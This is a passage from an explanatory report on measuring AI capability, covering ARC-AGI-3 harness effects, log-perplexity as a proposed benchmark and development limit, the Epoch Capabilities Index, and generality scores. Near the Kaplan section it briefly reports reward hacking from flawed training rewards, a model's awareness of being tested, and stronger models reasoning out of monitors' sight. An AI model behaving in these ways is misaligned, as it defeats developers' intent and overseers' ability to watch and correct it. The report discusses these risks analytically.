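| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 95.8% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 70.3%; Claude Fable 5.2: 79% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 100% |

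*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the newest figures, which the foundation released on 4 December. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads the standard setup with 81.2%. In the separate contest, where entries must run offline, Yi-Chia Chen won on ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25%, compared with 24% for the previous year's winner. The best contest entry on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56%. The foundation plans an early 2027 release of ARC-AGI-4, which is meant to test the invention of new ideas.

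### Why the setup changes the score

A language model needs software, called a harness, to show it each frame, pass on its moves and control what it remembers. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's own. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's harness kept the reasoning and summarised older material when the record grew too long.

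Chollet responded that it is fair to use general-purpose settings available to every customer, but not harnesses built for the benchmark. The foundation had good evidence for this distinction. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The harness seems to have supplied a strategy that suited only some of the games.

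The foundation now publishes two results, one from a standard setup and one from an adapted setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses the provider's method of summarising. GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard setup, depending on how much reasoning effort it used, and at least 96.7% at every effort level in the adapted setup.

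The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the 99.9% to the surrounding software, which is partly right. The same model does much worse without that software, but the software doesn't contain the rules of any game, so the model still had to discover them. Much of the gap between the two scores probably reflects how well a model can write notes to itself after losing its earlier reasoning. People who play the games don't have that problem, so the setup with the software is closer to human conditions. It also fits Chollet's definition better, since he treats the memory that a system updates while learning as part of the system.

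The standard setup is still useful for comparing companies' models through the same interface, but its scores don't show how well each model can do. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% with the standard setup and 97.5% with the adapted one. That difference is larger than the gap between Argon and Fable 5.2 on the standard setup. An ARC-AGI-3 score therefore means little unless the reader knows which setup was used.

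### What a full score shows

GPT-6 Astra's result is strong evidence that a model can learn unfamiliar games without instructions and with little trial and error. In the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games. It would be unreasonable to dismiss this rise in scores, because Chollet had already said in April that a rapid rise would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

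A full score does not show that a system learns efficiently in Chollet's sense, because the test counts only the actions taken during a game. His formula divides by priors plus experience, and ARC-AGI-3 measures neither the model's priors nor what it learned in training. The test relies on the games being new enough that this knowledge doesn't help much. A model that has already trained on thousands of similar games may need few actions in the test.

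Some evidence of this comes from Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the model's ARC-AGI-3 results with its results on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 when a puzzle combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though the test can't show what Anthropic trained on.

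The score also doesn't account for how much a run costs. GPT-6 Astra's best run on the standard setup cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 a game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. Chollet's paper mentions computation, time and energy as other kinds of efficiency to measure, and ranking by any of those might produce a very different order.

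It is also unclear how well success at these games predicts success at other work. The foundation says that a full score would not prove AGI, and that its games, unlike most real problems, have fixed rules and definite goals. Researchers also disagree about which ability the games test. The foundation designed them to test reasoning, but *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that scores depend more on perception than on planning. In 2019, Chollet suggested that a system with human-level ARC performance could learn roughly the range of tasks that people can. He called this highly speculative and warned that ARC might disappoint as chess had. The results from Cognizant's small model suggest that his warning was justified, at least for ARC-AGI-1.

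### Hidden games and human players

ARC-AGI-3 uses no specialists but still has a fixed set of tasks. Hiding the games prevents models from memorising them, but developers can still train models on the same kind of game. The foundation also replaces each version as models master it. The versions have different tasks and scoring rules, so their scores don't form a single scale for tracking progress over the years.

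The foundation could replace the human baseline, $h$, with an estimate it already has of the fewest actions that someone who knew a level's rules would need. On a single level, $h$ is the same for every AI, so replacing it usually wouldn't change which of two systems scores higher. Across levels, $h$ acts as a weight, so the overall order could change. The results would still rank AI systems, but a score of 100% would no longer be tied to human ability.

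Removing human tasks and priors is harder, and Chollet argues that it would be a mistake. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, but could not survive in most of the universe. Human intelligence is similarly broad but specialised. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. Since no system is good at everything, Chollet thinks one can compare two systems only on tasks that both can learn. His formula allows for different priors in principle, but measuring all of a system's knowledge is impractical, so he recommends comparing only systems with similar priors.

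This is a convincing argument that a test needs a scope, but the scope only has to be human if the test compares systems with people. A test could also compare two AI systems on tasks that no person can do. The demand for similar priors also creates a problem for Chollet's own tests. In his 2019 paper, he advises against using such a test on AI systems with more prior knowledge than the test assumes. Every leading language model has learned far more than Core Knowledge, probably including a good deal about ARC. The human testers had relevant prior knowledge too. For example, one of the public games gives the player three lives, a convention that anyone who has played arcade games will recognise.

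## Measuring how well a system predicts text

Chollet's tests try to keep a system's earlier learning out of the score. AI companies often do the opposite when they track the progress of their own language models. They measure how much a model has learned from its training by checking how well it predicts text it has never seen. Nobody has to write an answer key, because the text itself shows what comes next.

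Language models learn in two main stages. In pretraining, a base model learns from an enormous amount of text to predict each token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) from the tokens before it. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant or agent, using methods such as reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing tasks well. Log-perplexity, the usual measure of text prediction, applies to the base model.

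### How log-perplexity works

At each point in a text, a base model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its score depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability is $p_i$ for the $i$-th token, the log-perplexity over $N$ tokens is

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

A lower score is better, and a model that was always certain and always right would score 0. If a particular token comes next 70% of the time, a model gets its best average score by giving that token a probability of exactly 70%. Researchers also call this measure cross-entropy loss or pretraining loss. Perplexity is $e^L$. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is about as uncertain as someone guessing among four equally likely tokens.

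Suppose a text has four tokens, and a model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. With logarithms to base 2, the tokens' negative log probabilities are 1, 2, 1 and 3 bits, an average of 1.75 bits. With natural logarithms the average is about 1.21, and the perplexity is about 3.4 either way.

### Why prediction and compression are equivalent

This number of bits is also the size of the text after a computer uses the model to compress it. A method called arithmetic coding divides the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each possible first token, with widths equal to the model's probabilities. It keeps the segment for the actual first token, divides that segment in the same way for the second token, and so on. In the example, the final segment has a width of 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/8, or 1/128.

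Any number inside that segment identifies all four tokens. Since 1/128 is $2^{-7}$, writing down such a number takes about 7 binary digits, plus at most 2 extra. The recipient runs the same model, gets the same segments and uses the number to recover the text. The extra digits are negligible for a long text, so a model that predicts better produces a smaller file.

One can also turn a compressor into a predictor by giving each possible continuation $x$ a probability proportional to $2^{-\ell(x)}$, where $\ell(x)$ is the number of bits the compressor needs to store $x$. A continuation that takes one bit less is then twice as likely.

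OpenAI reports a log-perplexity of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a much newer model. The company doesn't state the base of its logarithms. If they are natural logarithms, the usual choice, dividing by $\ln 2$ gives about 1.31 and 1.10 bits per token. A million tokens would then compress to about 164,000 bytes with GPT-4 and 137,000 with the newer model, about 16% less.

Those file sizes leave out the model, which the recipient also needs and which may be far larger than the text. Leaving it out is fair if the model has never seen the text, but if the text is public, someone could hide a copy in the decompression program and send an almost empty file. Marcus Hutter, co-author of the measure of universal intelligence, launched the Hutter Prize in 2006 for compressing 100 megabytes of Wikipedia, which he later enlarged to a gigabyte. Each entry's size includes its decompression program,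 so hiding the text there doesn't help. This total size is also an upper limit on the text's Kolmogorov complexity, apart from a small allowance for the choice of reference machine. The rules limit memory and running time, which excludes large language models.

### Why better prediction might mean more intelligence

Predicting text can require working something out. For example, a file of code might include a test that a function adds up the list 3, 4, 5 correctly. A model that has only learned what code usually looks like can predict that the next token is a number, while one that can work out what the function does can predict 12.

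But most tokens are much easier than that, and log-perplexity averages over all of them. Suppose one token in a thousand requires difficult reasoning, and a new model raises the probability of the right token there from 1% to 90%. That would be a very large improvement in reasoning, but log-perplexity would fall by only $\ln(90)/1000$, or 0.0045. Another model could get the same reduction by raising the probability of every correct token by less than half a percent, perhaps by learning programmers' habits of spacing and naming.

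Developers still find average loss useful because it falls so regularly. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes how loss falls along a power law as developers increase model size, data or computation. On a graph with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line. A developer can therefore train small models and estimate the loss of a much larger one before paying to train it, although it is harder to estimate what the larger model will be able to do.

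### Pachocki's case for a shared benchmark

Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) that a measure based on perplexity could be "a shared benchmark for general intelligence". He thinks pretraining creates most of a model's intelligence and that later techniques draw out abilities the base model already has. He published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on internal code that the company had kept out of training.

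GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics, which OpenAI had been giving its models for more than a year. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be.

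His best argument is that the measure lasts. Benchmarks made for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were too easy by the time of GPT-4, and most current ones would be useless for testing GPT-2. Log-perplexity has no such ceiling, because even a very good model can usually predict a little better. It might also alert researchers to abilities that nobody has thought to test. Lorica (2026) agrees in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that log-perplexity has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

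The link between particular values and particular abilities is weaker. Pachocki says that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which values. Researchers still had to test a model on mathematics problems to learn what 0.76 meant. Zvi Mowshowitz, in the newsletter thezvi, adds that almost everything about these models improves over time, so loss may fall as mathematical ability rises without one causing the other. The model that solved the problems had also gone through later training, which must have contributed to its success.

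Loss and capability also improve at different rates. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same loss, although GPT-5.2 is far more capable. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only in small part to AI doing the research.

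If log-perplexity tracked general capability closely, other measures should have accelerated at about the same time. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on a METR research note, neither the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) nor METR's own index shows a matching break. METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use many tokens of output. A model asked for 317 times 913 can give the answer at once or write out the multiplication first. Log-perplexity measures how well the model predicts one token at a time, whereas the two indices allow it to write out its working.

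### What Pachocki concedes

Pachocki acknowledges four weaknesses:

- Companies train on different mixtures of data and test on different texts, so their figures are hard to compare.
- Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task that people care about.
- It misses progress outside pretraining, above all from chain-of-thought reasoning.
- Nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach.

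The lowest value is above zero because some text is unpredictable. A programmer may call a variable "total" or "sum", and nothing earlier in the file need settle which. A model's expected loss therefore has two parts:

$$L = H + D$$

$H$ is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that would remain for a perfect predictor. $D$ is the additional loss from the model's errors. Developers can measure $L$ but not $H$, so they don't know how much of the loss a better model could remove. If $H$ is 0.60, the improvement from 0.91 to 0.76 cut the avoidable loss nearly in half, from 0.31 to 0.16. If $H$ is 0.30, the same improvement cut it by only about a quarter.

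Pachocki expects that as models approach this limit, smaller improvements in perplexity will bring larger gains in intelligence. This is plausible if the remaining errors are mostly on tokens that need difficult reasoning. If so, perplexity can still rank models by intelligence, but a fall of 0.05 may reflect a far larger gain at one point on the scale than at another.

### Comparing models that divide text differently

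Two models can have different scores per token simply because their tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, work differently. A tokenizer that produces longer tokens leaves the model with fewer predictions to make, but each one is harder. The solution is to divide the total number of bits by the number of bytes in the original text, since that number is the same for every model. (In ordinary English text, a letter takes up one byte.) With natural logarithms, the conversion is

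$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{L}{\ln 2}\times\frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}}$$

Suppose a file contains a million bytes. Model X divides it into 250,000 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 1.10, while model Y divides it into 200,000 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 1.30.

| Model | Tokens | Log-perplexity | Bits per token | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 250,000 | **1.10** | 1.59 | 0.397 |
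| Y | 200,000 | 1.30 | 1.88 | **0.375** |

X looks better per token, but Y compresses the file more.

This problem may affect OpenAI's graph. The company switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for it. GPT-4 is at about 0.91 and GPT-4o at 0.904. If the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens from the same code and OpenAI made no correction, the actual improvement would be about 6%, even though the two figures are nearly equal.

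Microsoft avoided the problem by using the same tokenizer as OpenAI. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, announced that its MAI-2 Base model had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's code, close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Two companies can therefore make a direct comparison if one gives the other access to its test data. Suleyman called that access a special case and suggested that companies might need to report bits per byte and find other texts to share.

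Bits per byte corrects for the tokenizer but not for the choice of text. OpenAI's models may have trained on other code by the same engineers, written in the same style, which would give them an advantage on OpenAI's test. A neutral text would be fairer, but every company would have to keep it out of its training data.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and published its own loss figures. He calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it as the basis for a limit on development. His main evidence is a comparison of loss with Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

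The figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's charts. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so the losses of Claude models can't be compared with those of GPT models. Anthropic also tested its own models with their best internal settings and OpenAI's with public settings, which may favour Claude.

| Model | Loss, in the company's own units | Anthropic's capability index |
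|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Kaplan attributes such gains to large-scale reinforcement learning, which hardly affects the loss. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. The three Claude Sonnet models also have nearly the same loss, but their scores differ by more than 10 points.

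This is decisive evidence against using loss alone to rank finished models, but loss can still be informative. GPT-4.5 scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and neither was trained to reason at length before answering. Among Anthropic's seven models from June to November 2026, including three unreleased ones, the model with the lower loss also has the higher capability score in 20 of the 21 possible pairs. These models' later training was probably more alike than that of GPT-4o and o3, so differences between the base models show more clearly.

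*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's view that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. A good base model will usually become a capable system, but a weaker base model may become even more capable with enough reinforcement learning.

### Loss as a limit on development

Pachocki wants companies to agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. He hasn't proposed a first limit or a date. If OpenAI's loss kept falling at its recent rate, it would go from 0.732, the loss of its unreleased November model, to 0.70 in about two and a half months. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning but also track the capabilities of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to UA.News'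 *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), on 30 November OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining its next major model by at least six weeks.

Kaplan warns that a limit would give developers a reason to make their loss look worse than it should. They could change how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) declines at the end of training, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test data differ from that of the training data. None of these changes has to weaken the finished model, and customers don't pay for low loss, so the deception would cost almost nothing. To lower a score like the ECI, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. This is a strong objection to a limit, but it matters less for a scale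 that only ranks systems, since a company that wants a good rank has no reason to raise its loss.

A limit on pretraining could also push companies towards smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this would be more dangerous, because a mistake in how the training awards points can teach a model to pursue points instead of doing what its developers want. Models with larger base models did better in Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better: Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. Four models from one company are weak evidence, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested. Kaplan also acknowledges that stronger base models carry a risk, because they can do more of their reasoning without writing it down for monitors to read.

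### The people who wrote the text

Log-perplexity requires no specialist to grade answers and no human baseline. But OpenAI's engineers are specialists, and their code supplies both the questions and the answers. In general, people choose the test text and have written most of it.

The measure therefore rewards predicting what people write, whether or not it is right. If a programmer made a mistake, a model scores better by predicting the mistake than by predicting correct code. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a related warning from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score does not prove accuracy.

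Predicting a text well can take more ability than writing it did, so the scale isn't limited to human ability even though people wrote the text. For example, a page might list a very large number followed by its two prime factors. The author could start with the factors and multiply them, which is easy, but a model predicting the page from left to right has to find the factors from the product, which can be extremely hard. Similarly, a scientific paper may describe an experiment before giving a result that took years to obtain, and the model has to predict that result from the description.

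The choice of text can also change how models rank, as the choice of reference machine can in Legg and Hutter's measure. A model that predicts code better than another model but novels worse may score higher on a collection that is mostly code and lower on one that is half novels. Pachocki notes that results on code would be a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what they were trained on.

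OpenAI's version of the test also has a fixed set of tasks. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the data as a fixed snapshot of company code. Each token is in effect a question with one right answer. Keeping the code private makes it harder for other companies to train on the answers, but also prevents outsiders from checking the results.

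The method does not need a fixed text. Testers could collect newly written text every month and run every base model on it, including old ones, without designing any tasks. Average loss might vary with the subject matter, so they could compare models within a month, but a change in average loss between months would not necessarily show progress. They would also have to exclude AI-written text, because a model might do well partly by predicting its own style. The results would rank the models, but showing where human level falls in that ranking would require measuring how well people predict the same text.

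## Estimating a scale from the results of AI systems

Log-perplexity misses most of what a model gains after pretraining. Benchmark scores include those gains, but a single benchmark can only distinguish between models within a limited range of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero, although GPT-2 is far more capable. Similarly, o1 and o3 would both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. The paper therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, without using any human scores.

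### How the results determine a scale

Their approach is similar to item response theory, a statistical method that educational testers developed to compare pupils who had sat different exams. A pupil who scores 60% on a hard exam may be better than one who scores 80% on an easy exam, but the testers can only tell how hard each exam was from the pupils' results. Item response theory therefore estimates the pupils' ability and the questions' difficulty together, using all the results.

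The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts AI models in place of the pupils and whole benchmarks in place of the questions. It assumes that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function METR uses for time horizons. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. The slope, $\alpha_b$, controls how quickly scores rise around that point.

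Suppose two models score 88% and 27% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. Since $\sigma(2)$ is about 88% and $\sigma(-1)$ is about 27%, the first model is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty and the second is 1 unit below it, so they are 3 units apart. If the slope were 2, the same scores would put them only 1.5 units apart.

The method can also compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose again that all slopes are 1. Model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark and model B scores 88%, so B is 2 units above A. B then scores 27% on a harder benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 1 unit above B's capability. Model C, tested only on the harder benchmark, scores 73%, which puts its capability 1 unit above the benchmark's difficulty. C is therefore 4 units above A. Real results are never this consistent, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit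 best overall.

Slopes vary a good deal between benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, WeirdML, a programming benchmark, and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models near that difficulty, while WeirdML can compare models over a wider range.

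### The index in numbers

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, fewer than one in five of the possible combinations. By June 2026 the index drew on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and ProPakistani reported that it ranked 198 models. A model now needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, because scores near 0% or 100% are of little use in placing it on the scale.

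The results can't determine the scale's zero or its unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores, because the differences between capabilities and difficulties stay the same. Doubling them all and halving the slopes doesn't change the predicted scores either. Epoch therefore fixes two points by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale was fixed by the freezing and boiling points of water. Because the zero is arbitrary, a model with an ECI of 150 isn't "15% better" than one at 130, just as a day at 23°C isn't 15% hotter than one at 20°C.

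These are some of the scores in Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM-Tuned-Alpha 7B | April 2023 | 54.3 | 32.6 to 71.8 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
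| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

Small differences between the top models' scores mean little. In June, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from GPT-5.5 Pro, 161 points to 160. In the September data, Claude Fable 5 leads by 0.8 of a point, but the interval around each score is about 6 points wide. Both scores had also risen slightly by then, because Epoch recalculates all scores when new results come in.

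In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi reports that by November Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 173.4 and Gemini 4 Carbon was second at 169.8. These figures aren't comparable with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the index. Epoch finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Among non-reasoning models, the best score rose by 6 points a year. The newer trend predicted about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174, so Fable 5.2 is near the top of the expected range.

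One number can't describe everything a model can do, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Claude models, for instance, scored higher than their capability predicted on a coding benchmark and lower on one that uses images. But on benchmarks with more than 40 results, the formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores. Models with higher capability also tended to have longer METR time horizons, even though the index uses no human working times. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the horizon.

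### Whether ten points is always the same amount

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. The formula gives such a jump a definite meaning, because gaining ten points multiplies a model's ratio of marks won to marks lost on a benchmark by $e^{10\alpha_b}$, wherever the model starts. This factor is about 2.2 on WeirdML and 8.2 on ARC-AGI.

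Critics of the index object that this equality comes from the assumed curve and not from the results. Other S-shaped curves may fit benchmark scores about as well, and they would space the models differently. Take three models that score 50%, 88% and 98% on one benchmark, and compare the gap between the first two with the gap between the last two:

| Assumed curve | From 50% to 88% | From 88% to 98% | Second gap as a share of the first |
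|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, as in the ECI | 1.99 | 1.90 | 95% |
| Cumulative bell curve | 1.17 | 0.88 | 75% |
| Complementary log-log, which is lopsided | 1.12 | 0.61 | 55% |

The models stay in the same order under all three curves. But the second improvement is about as large as the first with the logistic curve, and little more than half as large with the lopsided curve. If each benchmark could have its own curve shape, the results would determine only the order of the models.

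IQ has the same weakness. Test designers fit the scores to a bell curve, so the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 by construction. Nobody has shown that the two steps represent the same difference in intelligence.

In practice, the choice of curve probably matters less for the index than it does in the table. Models are tested on several benchmarks of different difficulty, so an extreme score on one usually comes with a moderate score on another. The critics accept that a different curve would leave the broad picture much the same. They add that replacing every ECI score with the model's rank hardly changes the graph, since the two correlate at about 0.97. That is reassuring about the graph's shape, but it also shows that the graph depends little on the exact distances between scores.

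Even with a perfect choice of curve, the index would measure how readily a model gets marks on benchmarks, and marks needn't be proportional to what people mean by capability. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than a friend who gets 4, but not 50% better. Epoch concedes part of this, noting that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points.

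### Benchmarks that follow the models

A more serious criticism is that the benchmarks change along with the models. A benchmark can't distinguish current models if they all score 0% or all score 100%, so benchmark makers aim for questions that separate them. Epoch's selection reinforces this, since one of its stated aims is to collect benchmarks that models haven't yet mastered.

This can make progress appear to change speed. Suppose AI systems improve every year by 2 points at language and 10 points at reasoning. An index that is 80% language and 20% reasoning rises by 3.6 points a year. If test makers then lose interest in language and the proportions reverse, it rises by 8.4 points a year. Progress seems to have more than doubled in speed, although neither skill is improving any faster. These numbers are invented, but the two rates have the same ratio as Epoch's 14 and 6 points a year.

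Something like this could have happened in 2024, when reasoning models appeared along with many new benchmarks for mathematics, programming and problems with many steps. If the index tilted towards the strengths of the newest models, they would pull ahead very quickly on the new tests, and this would appear in the fit partly as higher capability and partly as steeper slopes. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 do have steeper slopes, about 1.5 times those of earlier ones on average, or up to twice as steep without the penalty in the fitting procedure that pulls slopes together.

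This evidence is suggestive at best, because a benchmark's slope also depends on how much its questions vary in difficulty. The newer benchmarks may be steeper simply because their questions are more similar in difficulty.

As a partial check, Epoch AI looked for the same change in three other measures in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks also sped up when reasoning models arrived, but a WeirdML index did not. Epoch suggests that recent training hasn't prepared models for WeirdML's conditions, which allow five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

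The critics interpret the same results differently. METR's suite combines a set of very short software tasks with a set of longer ones, and the longer ones seem to separate models more sharply. The mathematics index consists mostly of benchmarks from 2024 or later. Both could therefore share the ECI's distortion, whereas WeirdML is a single benchmark rather than a combination. On this reading, the agreement among the three measures is much weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be.

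Both explanations fit the data. Epoch adds that the measures showing faster progress are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well, so the acceleration may not be general. An index with the same mix of skills at every level of difficulty would help. Until there is one, the ECI is good evidence that models have improved enormously and decent evidence of how they rank, but weaker evidence that general progress more than doubled in speed.

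### Measuring how evenly a system succeeds

Item response theory estimates difficulty from the results of whichever systems took the test. If difficulty were calculated from the tasks themselves, one could measure a single system without comparing it to others. The difficulty of a maze might depend on its size and the number of steps to the exit. In José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, the difficulty of a letter sequence is its calculated complexity.

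Let $\psi(h)$ be the share of tasks of difficulty $h$ that a system solves. Its capability is the area under that curve:

$$\Psi=\int \psi(h)\,dh$$

Two systems can have the same capability but very different patterns of success. A second quantity, the spread, is larger when a system fails at easy tasks while solving hard ones:

$$S=\sqrt{2\int h\,\psi(h)\,dh-\Psi^2}$$

Generality is $1/S$. Consider three systems and tasks whose difficulty runs evenly from 0 to 10:

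| System | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder | 5 | 0 | infinite |
| Solves 80% up to difficulty 5 and 20% above it | 5 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| Solves half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |

All three would score 50% on the whole test, but only the first is predictable, because if it can solve a task, it can solve every easier one. The third may do extremely well on one kind of task and fail completely at another.

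The measure identifies specialized systems, which an average score can hide. On letter sequences, two programs built around arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the 48 people who took the test. They solved some difficult sequences that followed that pattern but failed simple ones that followed another. People aren't perfectly general either. Of 496 people who tried a set of mazes, about 13% did worse on the easier ones than on the harder ones.

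This differs from general intelligence in psychology, which concerns how strongly scores on different tests correlate across a population. That correlation is a property of the group and can't show how general any one member is. Spread can be calculated for a single system, which is useful for AI because there is no natural population of AI systems.

The weak point is the measure of difficulty. Even on a simple task, sorting 150 flowers into three species, the choice of measure changed which of 419 programs ranked first. A neural network had the highest capability when difficulty depended on how many similar flowers belonged to another species, but a much simpler linear method did when difficulty depended on the number of questions a decision tree needed to identify the flower. For a test that includes both translation and route planning, it is hard to say what a common measure would be.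 One can always estimate difficulty from how other systems did, but then the result again depends on which systems are in the population.

A high generality score also applies only to the kinds of task in the test. GPT-5 could look very general on a test with no questions about long-term memory.

### Rating what each question demands

Another approach is to measure difficulty on several scales instead of one. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates questions on 18 scales like those Romero and colleagues started from, including logical reasoning, spatial navigation, understanding other minds and knowledge of the natural sciences. *Scales++* (2025) uses most of the same scales to choose small subsets of benchmark questions, with the language model GPT-4o rating every question from 0 to 5 on each scale.

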